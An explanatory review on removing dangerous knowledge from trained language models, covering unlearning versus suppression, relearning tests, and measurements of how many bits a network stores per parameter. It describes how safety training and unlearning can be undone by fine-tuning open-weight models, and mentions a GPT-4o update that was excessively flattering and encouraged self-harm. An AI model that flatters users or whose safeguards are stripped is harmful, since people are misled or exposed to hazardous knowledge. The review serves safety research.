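# What capacity limits imply about whether dangerous knowledge can be removed from trained models

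## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a trained model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and it stores a great deal of factual knowledge from its training documents. Some of that knowledge is dangerous if misused, such as how to break into computer systems or work with pathogens. Researchers have therefore tried to remove selected knowledge from models after training, which is called machine unlearning. Other researchers have measured capacity, the largest amount of information about its training data that a network can store. These two lines of research have mostly been separate, but they are related. If a network can store only a limited amount, it makes sense to ask how much it has stored about a given subject and how much remains after an attempt to delete it.

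### How facts get into the weights

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Most training happens in pretraining, when an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

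Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe learning as lossy compression. Training turns data into weights and loses some of the detail, and no one chooses where the facts are stored. To study this process, they trained small models on invented biographies, each with a name and six attributes such as birthplace and employer. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Progress then stalled, and it stalled for longer when the data included more people. One explanation is that a model needs several exposures to the same person before it can pick out the link between that person and their birthplace. (An exposure is one encounter with a given fact during training, in any wording.) The models began to attach particular attributes to particular names only after this plateau. Earlier studies had found that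 recall in such models works roughly like a database lookup. The early part of the network assembles the name into a query, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, return the associated attributes.

The invented biographies also make it easy to count information. If a person in the data is equally likely to come from any of eight cities, three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the city, because each question can halve the list. The person's birthplace therefore carries three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3). Zucchet and colleagues measure knowledge against the prediction error of an ideal model that has learned how common each city is but nothing about individuals. In this example, that error is three bits. A model that names the right city with certainty has zero error, and the three bits must have come from its weights. For a thousand such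 people, with birthplaces drawn independently, the total is 3,000 bits. Dividing a network's capacity by its number of parameters gives bits per parameter, the usual unit for comparing networks of different sizes.

Researchers use the word "memorization" in more than one way. Zucchet and colleagues reserve it for wording, so a model that can reproduce an exact sentence about Paris has memorized that sentence, while a model that can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France in a new sentence has knowledge. Measuring capacity requires a wider sense, in which memorization is any storage of information about particular training data beyond what general patterns would supply. In this sense, a model that has stored an invented person's birthplace has memorized it, however the model phrases it.

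### What later training changes

Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove or substantially change this knowledge afterwards. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to add facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews literature suggesting that fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to draw on what it learned in pretraining.

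Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what happens to an ability when fine-tuning appears to remove it. They used toy models, in which they could be sure which abilities were present. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on examples where the two counts always differed by the same amount. A model can pass that training by keeping the old counter and adding a constant to its result. Across their experiments, they found that fine-tuning made similar small changes, which they called "wrappers", around an ability that still worked. In many cases they could restore the original behaviour by removing a few weights or neurons. Counting letters is very different from virology, but the experiment shows that fine-tuning can completely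 change a model's behaviour while only slightly changing the mechanism that produces it.

Unlearning is further training with a more ambitious aim, which is to delete chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Its designers work with a forget set, the data whose knowledge should go, and a retain set, the data on which performance should stay. One family of methods runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, by minimising

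−L(forget) + α · L(retain),

where L is the model's prediction error and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. The error on forbidden text goes up while the error on everything else stays low. A widely tested alternative, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), disturbs the model's internal activations when it reads hazardous text and holds them steady when it reads harmless text. Neither recipe measures how much information is left in the weights. Each one rewards the model for responding differently, and a wrapper could earn that reward.

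### Suppression and removal

Knowledge has been removed from a model when it is no longer in the weights, and only suppressed when it is still there but the model no longer shows it. A person asking the model questions may be unable to tell which has happened, and the word "unlearning" can mean either. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, set the goal that a system should neither exhibit nor retain the unwanted knowledge, but describe the practice as "deliberate suppression or removal".

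Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want the field to stop using one word for both removal and suppression. In practice, they find, unlearning methods make certain outputs less likely, scramble internal representations, overwrite a fact with a substitute, train the model to say it does not know, or put a filter around the model. All of these can be useful, but none guarantees that the influence of the data is gone. They also argue that a lower score after unlearning on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security, measures suppression.

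Many developers knowingly choose suppression over real removal. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, real removal can require changing all of a model's parameters, which is expensive and may damage the model's other abilities.

### A definition in bits

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the distinction a precise form. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (The answer is 1948.) Treat that answer as a random variable Y, something that could have come out otherwise, and imagine training the same model twice: once in our world, and once in a world whose documents all give 1949. The trained weights, θ, will differ between the two worlds because the answer differs. Now apply an unlearning procedure U to both models. If U has removed the fact, the weights it leaves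 behind should show no predictable difference. Training involves chance, so they need not be identical, but nothing in them should depend on which year was true. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it equals H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ)), the uncertainty about the year before anyone inspects the unlearned weights minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally likely years, the first term is one bit, so the mutual information is one bit if the weights determine the year and zero if they give no help. Intermediate values are also possible. A reader of the weights who could name the right year only three times out of four, whichever year was true, would get about 0.19 bits.

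This definition is much stricter than checking answers. A model trained to give the wrong year every time scores zero on the test but still has all the information, because anyone who knows the trick can recover the right answer. The definition also covers every possible way of reading the weights, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it is much easier to show by experiment that information remains than that it is gone. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit in their own experiment, where they retrain a model on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and check whether other, unrelated ones come back.

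The definition also applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history knows that the World Health Organization is not a million years old, and no unlearning procedure could be expected to remove that knowledge. The definition is even harder to apply to skills, because the test needs a set of independent facts and the ability to write code can't be divided into such facts. This matters because part of what makes a model dangerous is skill. Deeb and Roger also grant that safety does not strictly require removal. It would be enough to make the knowledge sufficiently hard to access, but that difficulty is hard to assess, and they point out that people have overestimated it before.

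### The never-exposed model

The other standard compares the unlearned model with a model trained without the unwanted data, called a never-exposed model or, in some papers, an oracle. In the classical version, as Yoon and colleagues state it, unlearning a forget set F from training data D succeeds when its results are indistinguishable, exactly or to within a stated tolerance, from those of retraining from scratch on D without F.

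*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to safety. In a privacy case, F is a particular set of records. In a safety case, F is a sample of an unwanted capability, and the never-exposed model must be trained without any data directly related to that capability, whether or not the data is in the sample. Suppose a website demands the deletion of its one page on the World Health Organization. A model retrained without that page will still give 1948 as the organization's founding year, because the date appears in hundreds of other places in the training data. The deletion fully meets the privacy standard, but by Deeb and Roger's standard it has removed nothing.

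Unlike the mutual-information test, comparison with a never-exposed model accounts for guessable facts. The never-exposed model will get some questions right by inference or luck, and its score shows how many right answers to expect from a model without the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues observe that scoring lower than this is no improvement. A model that refuses every question on a subject behaves quite differently from one that was never trained on it. The comparison is expensive because it requires training a second model, and many evaluations omit it.

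An unlearned model should both behave and relearn like a never-exposed one. Relearning means training an unlearned model again to see how much of the lost performance returns, and how fast. Lee and colleagues showed why matching behavior is not enough. They took a small model that had learned both English and Korean and trained it to copy the outputs of one that had seen only English, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they then trained both on Korean, the copy learned the language considerably faster than the model it was imitating, so its weights had evidently kept something useful.

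### Why released weights raise the stakes

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. When a company serves a model through an interface, users see only its outputs. The company can filter requests and replies, check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can also go back to an earlier version of the model. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI did this after it updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and outsiders found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Suppressed knowledge behind several such barriers may be safe enough, because an attacker has to get past all of them while the company is watching.

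An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Its users can switch off any filter that ships with it, and its makers cannot recall it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, concludes that safety training is the only protection that still applies after release. It adds that one competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which users without that expertise can then download. A single failure of suppression can therefore make the dangerous knowledge widely available.

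Some companies let customers fine-tune the models they serve, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safeguards this way. Even perfect removal would not make an open-weight model safe forever. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome. Tamper resistance measures how much further training it takes to give an open-weight model a capability that its developers kept out or removed. Removal is worthwhile here because an attacker only needs a way to bring suppressed knowledge to the surface, but has to find removed knowledge elsewhere and teach it to the model.

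Knowing how much a network can hold may tell us little about how much knowledge survives an attempt to remove it. Both quantities are measured in bits, and a network cannot retain a fact it has no room for. But capacity is a ceiling on everything the network stores, and dangerous knowledge may be a very small part of the total. A million facts like the eight-city birthplace, at three bits each, take up three million bits. A network with a billion parameters that could hold just one bit in each would have room for them more than three hundred times over.

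## How many bits can a network store per parameter?

Most measurements on well-trained language models find between two and four bits per parameter, so one bit is a low guess. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, cites that range. A 2026 estimate on very small networks is lower, at about 0.8 bits. Researchers get all of these figures by training models on invented data whose information content they know exactly.

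### Counting facts about invented people

Most later work starts from a measurement by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) in *Physics of Language Models*. They break knowledge into a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996). A program draws the values at random for up to 20 million invented people and writes biographies like the ones Zucchet and colleagues later used. As with the eight cities earlier, the number of possible values determines how many bits each attribute contains. There are 200 birth cities (7.6 bits), 300 universities (8.2), 100 majors (6.6), 263 employers (8.0), two genders (1.0) and 67,200 birth dates (16.0), for a total of about 47.6 bits per person.

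The names also carry information, because the program picks them from 160 million possibilities and the network has to learn which ones are in use. With a million people, one in 160 possible names is used, which adds another 7.3 bits per person. The dataset therefore holds about 55 million bits.

A network usually learns some of this well and some of it badly, so the count has to give credit for partial knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li define the capacity ratio as

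R = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P,

where N is the number of people, P the number of parameters, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The network's prediction error is p₁ on a person's name and p₂ on all of that person's attributes together. One way to read e^p₂ is as the number of equally likely combinations that the network still leaves open. If it has learned nothing about individuals, e^p₂ equals S₀, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If it is certain and right, e^p₂ is 1 and the person contributes the full 47.6 bits. Only the words that carry facts enter the calculation, so a network earns nothing for predicting the stock phrases around them.

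Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that a network cannot score more bits than its weights hold. The data can affect the answers only through the weights, and weights with 2^B possible settings can carry at most B bits about data drawn at random. The limit requires random data because a designer could build a fixed set of facts into the architecture, and the network would then need no trained weights to reproduce them.

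The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. Each person's facts appeared 1,000 times in training, nearly always in new wording. The best networks at every scale stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the networks learned practically all of it. Capacity stayed at about 2 bits per parameter when the researchers varied the number of attributes, the length of the values and the size of the vocabulary over wide ranges, but it fell to about 1 when each person's facts appeared only 100 times.

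These bits are mostly usable knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the networks to answer questions about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The networks answered almost as well as they could complete the original biographies, except at the very edge of capacity, where accuracy fell by a factor of 1.2. But this result depends on the biographies' varied wording. When each person had a single biography with fixed wording, the networks stored only slightly fewer bits, yet earlier work by the same researchers had found that fine-tuning networks trained this way brings out almost none of the facts. So two networks can store nearly the same number of bits when only one of them can answer questions about what it has stored.

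Based on the ratio of 2 bits per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. This is an extrapolation from networks at most a fourteenth of that size. They also believe that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined, but this is closer to a guess. They estimate that the two sources contain 20.5 billion words, so the comparison assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, a figure they did not measure.

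### Counting random strings

A network trained on biographies also has to learn some English, which the count leaves out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no patterns to learn. They built strings of 64 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text, typically words or parts of words), drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. No token or string helps to predict another, so a trained network must have memorized anything it can predict about a string.

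Their measure uses the link between prediction and compression. Anyone who has a model that predicts a text well can use it to write the text in a shorter code, because a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Adding this up over all the tokens gives the code length. For N strings of S tokens each, from a vocabulary of V,

memorized bits = N · S · log₂ V − code length under the trained model.

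Suppose a string has 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 equally likely possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so the string carries 704. A model that was not trained on the string can at best give each token a probability of 1/2,048, so the code length is 704 bits and the model has memorized nothing. Suppose that after training, the model gives the correct token a probability of one half in 48 positions and still 1/2,048 in the other 16. The code length falls to 48 × 1 + 16 × 11 = 224 bits, so the model has memorized 704 − 224 = 480 bits, or about two thirds of the string. Yet if we sampled text from the model's predictions, the chance of getting the whole string would be one in 2²²⁴, which is too small for it ever to happen in practice.

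To find a network's capacity, Morris and colleagues trained it on larger and larger sets of strings. Networks memorized small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorized bits levelled off, and they took the highest total as the capacity. They tested networks of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, training each for a million steps and repeating each run from five random starting points. Capacity grew almost in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A million-parameter network can therefore hold the equivalent of about 5,100 strings.

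Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, got a similar result with a network of 2.2 million parameters, and showed how much patience the measurement takes. The network stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Growth had slowed by then but had not stopped. (Their main subject is adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, which held between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter.)

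### What happens with real text

A model can get better at predicting random strings only by memorizing them, but it can predict much of a real sentence just by knowing English. So when Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with deduplicated web text, they needed a new baseline to subtract, and they used a reference model trained on much more text. They count a passage as memorized only to the extent that the model under test predicts it better than the reference model does.

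As the training set grew, the amount memorized rose until the network was close to full, and then fell. Performance on unseen text got worse as the information in the training set approached the network's capacity, and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network with no room left to store passages separately has to share storage between them, and that what the passages have in common is general patterns. They present this as a theory, but it fits the timing of these changes.

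With enough training data, the networks completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so a correct completion at that point is evidence of good prediction rather than memory. But this was true only on average. In a network of 20 million parameters trained well past its capacity, the most memorized passages tended to be those with the rarest words. Most of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew in a collection that was otherwise English, and the network could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

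Large models are far past this point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of the text. Text compresses well, but by far less than a factor of 2,000, so the weights cannot hold most of the detail in the training data.

### Precision and architecture

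Computers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit or 32-bit number, but networks use only a small part of that space. Morris and colleagues found an average capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter at 16 bits (half precision) and 3.83 at 32 bits (full precision). Doubling the storage space increased capacity by only 9%.

Allen-Zhu and Li quantized trained networks, meaning they rounded the weights to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits (int8) had a negligible effect, even on networks that were already full, so these networks stored two bits of knowledge per 8-bit weight, a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter, although four bits should in principle have been plenty for two bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li had tried only one quantization package, and they suggested that networks might do better if they were trained at low precision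 from the start.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this idea in *Linger and Lose*, using the biography method on networks of 2.5 to 50 million parameters. Their int8 networks kept 93% to 98% of the capacity of 16-bit ones at the three smaller sizes and 75% at the largest. The int4 networks kept 89% at the smallest size but only 32% at the largest. Networks with ternary weights, which can take just three values, kept 36% at the smallest size and 6% at the largest.

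Limited room in the coarse weights was not the whole explanation. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar followed the larger ternary networks through training, they saw measured capacity rise and then collapse. Changing how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) fell over time raised the final figure 4.3 times at the largest size. They then checked collapsed networks of 25 million parameters fact by fact. The whole increase in error was on the month of birth, which these networks had never learned to predict, and their other predictions had not changed. The formula adds up the errors on all of a person's attributes, so confident wrong guesses about the month cancel out bits credited for knowing the university or the employer. A bit count can therefore collapse while most of the facts are still stored, which limits how far it can be trusted.

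The network's design makes less difference than its precision. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs and found that all of them stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. A network trained without feed-forward layers, which earlier work had identified as where networks look up attributes, stored just as much per parameter in its attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text. The designs differed more after only 100 exposures, when LLaMA and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2 and networks without feed-forward layers stored more than 1.5 times less. These differences therefore seem to reflect how quickly a network learns rather than how much it can hold.

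Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of the network for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 "experts" per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Its capacity per parameter, counting all of its parameters, was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary network. Storage therefore depends much more on a model's total size than on how much of it is in use at any moment. Allen-Zhu and Li did not quantize these models, as *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out, so the combined effect of quantization and a mixture-of-experts design on capacity is unknown.

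Allen-Zhu and Li also mention an experiment that they considered too uninteresting to report in full. In networks close to capacity, removing the last layer could destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge. They compare this to a safe with several combination locks. If facts are spread across layers in this way, nobody can remove a subject from a nearly full network by finding and deleting the layer that holds it.

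### Why the figures disagree

Two further estimates from 2026 help to explain the gap between 2 and 3.6, and add a puzzle of their own.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) simplified the biography task and tested it on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Each fact is three tokens, such as "Paris, capital of, France", but the pairings are random instead of real. The network takes two tokens as input and must produce the third. The researchers searched for the smallest network that could get every fact right, tuned the training settings thoroughly, and allowed up to 40,000 exposures, forty times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li.

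When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all sets of 1,560 facts or more, with signs of levelling off. Their headline result appears to contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter because it leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers representing each token in the vocabulary. The number of facts a network could memorize grew exponentially with its width (the length of each list), so larger sets of facts needed fewer and fewer parameters per fact outside the table. But the vocabulary grows with the number of facts in these experiments, which makes the table grow too. For the largest set, 49,920 facts, the smallest successful network had only 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 in it.

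Capacity stayed at roughly two bits per parameter in a separate test that moved most of the parameters out of the table. The test kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the vocabulary by a factor of 48. The results work out at about 2.2 bits per parameter with the largest vocabulary and 1.8 with the smallest, so the table alone does not seem to explain the capacity.

The low estimate comes from Song and Ye (2026), *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They gave tiny networks of about 5,600 to 21,000 parameters random four-token inputs, each with a random label from 115 possibilities. Each label carries 6.8 bits, and only the labels count toward capacity. Capacity grew by 0.785 bits for each added parameter, with a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825.

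| Study | What the network stores | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in English biographies | 1 million to 500 million | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | 0.1 million to 20 million | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | 2.2 million | 3.95 (longest run) |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts of three tokens | up to about 0.3 million | 2.04 to 2.19 (larger sets) |
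| Song and Ye | One random label per input | 5,600 to 21,000 | 0.785 |

Training length accounts for some of the spread. Tan and colleagues would have reported a figure 23% lower if they had stopped training after 16,000 steps. Tuning also matters. When Basareh and colleagues adjusted only the two settings that earlier studies had adjusted, they needed much larger networks to store the same facts.

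English may explain part of the remaining difference. A network trained on biographies also learns grammar and phrasing, which aren't counted, whereas every token of a random string is. Allen-Zhu and Li got slightly lower ratios when another model had rewritten the biographies and added irrelevant details. But Basareh and colleagues used no English, trained for far longer, and still got about 2 bits per parameter, so the task itself seems to matter. Retrieving the right answer for a given pair of tokens may take more weights per bit than continuing a string. The criterion for success may matter too. Basareh and colleagues accept a network only if it gets every fact right, whereas Morris and colleagues give credit for strings that a network has half learned, and an overloaded network may hold more bits in total than one with a perfect score. None of these experiments separates the effect of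 the task from that of the criterion.

The figure of 0.8 probably reflects how the networks were trained more than the networks themselves. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. Engineers use both to discourage memorization. Song and Ye wanted a reference point for networks trained exactly this way, and they describe their totals as amounts the networks achieved, not as upper limits. Small size alone can't explain the figure, because Basareh and colleagues stored 1,560 facts at more than 2 bits per parameter in a network of fewer than 7,000 parameters.

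### What a capacity figure cannot tell

All of these measurements are lower bounds, as Morris and colleagues say of their own figure, because training may never find the weights that would store the most. The only hard ceiling is the size of the file, which is 16 bits per parameter at half precision. No one has seen a network store more than 4 bits per parameter, but no one has proved that it can't. Capacity figures are therefore good evidence that a network had room for something, but weaker evidence that it lacked room.

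These estimates also come from small networks. The largest in the biography experiments had half a billion parameters, and the largest in the random-string measurements had 20 million. Morris and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but they used those to test whether an outsider can tell which passages were in the training data. The ratio is steady enough across the sizes tested that extending it to larger models is reasonable, but these experiments did not measure it there.

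A network also doesn't necessarily use all the capacity it has. Song and Ye's main experiment used arithmetic tables, which a network can either memorize or work out from a rule. Some of their networks had well over the capacity needed to memorize the table, but learned the rule without first memorizing the table. So we can't tell from a network's capacity whether it has memorized a given subject or learned rules for it.

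The largest difficulty in applying these limits to dangerous knowledge is measuring that knowledge in bits. Nobody knows the pool of possible facts from which the facts of virology were drawn, and many of them follow partly from others, so they take less capacity to store. Basareh and colleagues found this effect even in artificial data. When every fact also held in reverse, as with siblings, smaller networks could store the same number of facts.

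If a model with 7 billion parameters can store 2 bits in each, 100,000 separate hazardous facts, each containing as much information as an invented biography, would take up only about one three-thousandth of its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's peak measurements, taken under controlled conditions on data they designed, range from 2.0 to 2.3 bits per parameter, a spread of 15%. Measurements of total capacity are therefore far too imprecise to show whether the model contains those facts.

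## Which facts does a model end up storing?

A network's capacity limits how much it can store, but training determines which facts it stores. The main influence is how often a fact appears in the training text. The model is more likely to store facts that appear more often, although the surrounding text and the size of the model also matter a great deal.

### Repetition and dilution

Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and 100 exposures gave only about 1 bit. A thousand exposures is not unusual for a famous fact. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that the capital of the United States might appear a thousand times in one pass through Wikipedia and a million times in one pass through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. A detail from a single specialist paper might appear once or twice.

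Those networks were trained only on useful biographies. To test the effect of diluting useful facts, Allen-Zhu and Li drew one eighth of the training text from useful biographies and the rest from "junk", the biographies of 100 million other invented people. There were so many of these people that almost none appeared often enough for the network to learn anything about them. Training ran eight times as long so that each person in the useful biographies still appeared 100 times, but the network's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20.

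More repetition made up for most of this. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, capacity was 3 times lower with 300 exposures to each useful person, 1.5 times lower with 600, and still 1.3 times lower with 1,000.

The junk slowed down the learning of everything else. It can't have filled the network, which learned almost none of it. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. When every useful biography began with a special token, the twentyfold loss shrank to twofold, and with 300 exposures it disappeared. The network learned during training, without being told, that text with this token was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could play the same role in real training data. If so, a model is more likely to store a rare fact from a source it can recognise as informative.

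### Model size and training passes

Real facts behave in much the same way. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained networks of up to 500 million parameters on a table of ten million real companies, with fields such as founding date and legal representative. They counted facts instead of bits, and defined capacity as the largest number of facts that a network could learn with about 95% accuracy. For a fixed number of passes through the data, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Extra passes brought diminishing returns, which they fitted with

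C(E) = C* − a · e^(−bE),

where E is the number of passes, C* is the ceiling, and a and b are constants. The networks could memorize almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 passes, and they levelled off at around 1,000.

Lu and colleagues then extrapolated their line by a factor of about 3,000 to Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the database to memorize all of it. Open-weight models with a trillion parameters now exist, but ordinary pretraining is unlikely to show them most of Wikidata's facts 100 times.

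Facts also compete with each other. When Lu and colleagues trained a network on two kinds of fact at once, the more frequent kind interfered with learning the rarer one. The order of training had an even stronger effect. A network trained only on book authors could name 76% of them, but after further training on the longitudes of companies it could name none. The researchers suggest that later text may overwrite rare facts seen only early in pretraining. Their experiment probably exaggerates this, since it switched completely from one kind of fact to the other, while pretraining mixes them. The score of zero also doesn't prove that the weights no longer held the authors' names.

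Repeating a fact in one form may not help a model learn it in another. In the same study, learning a fact in both directions (company to representative and representative to company) took as much room as learning two unrelated facts. The saving Basareh and colleagues found was for symmetrical facts, like being someone's sibling.

### Thresholds

The junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment was random, whereas most real training text has patterns worth learning. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. When they held the share of biographies fixed, models below a certain size learned almost none of them, and somewhat larger models learned most. They found the same abrupt change when they held model size fixed and raised the share of biographies. A model with 410 million parameters,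 trained on 1.28 million biographies, scored near zero when the biographies made up 30% of the text and 80% when they made up 40%.

Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture with 20% biographies until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, three times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li needed to fill their networks. The model still scored near zero. So the number of exposures can't be the whole explanation, and a fact's share of the training text must matter too.

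Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A network with limited room lowers its average error the most by storing whatever saves the most error per bit. Suppose a fact accounts for a share f of everything the network has to predict. Storing one bit of that fact lowers the average error by f bits. The network could instead spend the bit on patterns in web text. If its error on web text is C + A · M^(−α), where M is its capacity and C, A and α are constants, one more bit of capacity lowers that error by αA / M^(α+1). When the fact makes up only a small part of the mixture, it is therefore worth storing only if

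f > αA / M^(α+1).

Below this frequency, the network makes the best use of its capacity by ignoring the fact, even if it has room to store it. As the network grows, it runs out of common patterns to learn, so the threshold falls. The theory predicted that the threshold would be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.28, and Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer.

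This may also explain why extra exposures helped the model learn the useful facts despite the junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments but did nothing here. Each person in the junk appeared only once or twice, so storing facts about them reduced error very little, and the useful biographies were still the best thing to learn. With web text, the model can still reduce its error more by learning other things in it than by storing the facts.

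The knapsack theory oddly implies that removing training data can make a model learn more facts, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this. When a model was learning almost none of the 1.28 million biographies, they removed 44% of them. The remaining people then appeared more often, and accuracy rose to about 40%. When they removed only 37.5%, accuracy stayed near zero. A model can therefore store more from a small, often repeated collection than from a large one that takes up the same share of the text.

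The theory assumes that a network uses its capacity as well as possible, which real training may not achieve. Real sources also mix easy and hard facts, which makes the jump less sharp. But Gu and colleagues found signs of the same relationship in three families of published models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2). They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a topic appears in training text, and found that larger models could generally answer questions about less popular topics. They also saw a threshold for a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, so the effect isn't limited to facts.

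### Obscure facts in current models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests the link between size and obscurity on a much larger scale. Its author, Bojie Li, compiled 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Li used a series of six reference models to sort the questions into seven tiers. A question's tier depends on which model in the series is the first to get it right, and tier 7 is for questions that all six got wrong. The last column shows how many percentage points a model's score rises for every tenfold increase in parameters.

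| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Parameters | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | – | 2.2 |

Model size makes the most difference in the middle difficulty tiers, because nearly every model can recall the easiest facts and few open-weight models can recall the hardest. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised the overall score by 15.9 points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did not recall measurably more facts than older ones of the same size, although their scores on reasoning tests had risen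 quickly.

The tiers depend on what the reference models happened to know, so they are not an independent measure of rarity. Five of those models were also among the 93. Li checked whether this overlap mattered by leaving out one model at a time. The fit hardly changed, but every version used the same tiers. The regression also doesn't account for how much text each model trained on, so some of the apparent effect of size could be an effect of training on more text.

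In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), two outside researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, flagged 9.4% of the first version's questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the code raised small models' scores in a way that the original paper said it didn't. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had generated the original paper, code and dataset in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The link between size and knowledge held up much better. Benjamin and Lawrence put R² between 0.78 and 0.92, depending on the scoring, and the gain per tenfold increase in size stayed near 15 points in every reasonable subset of models. The 91% figure comes from a revised version with simpler scoring and 89 fewer questions.

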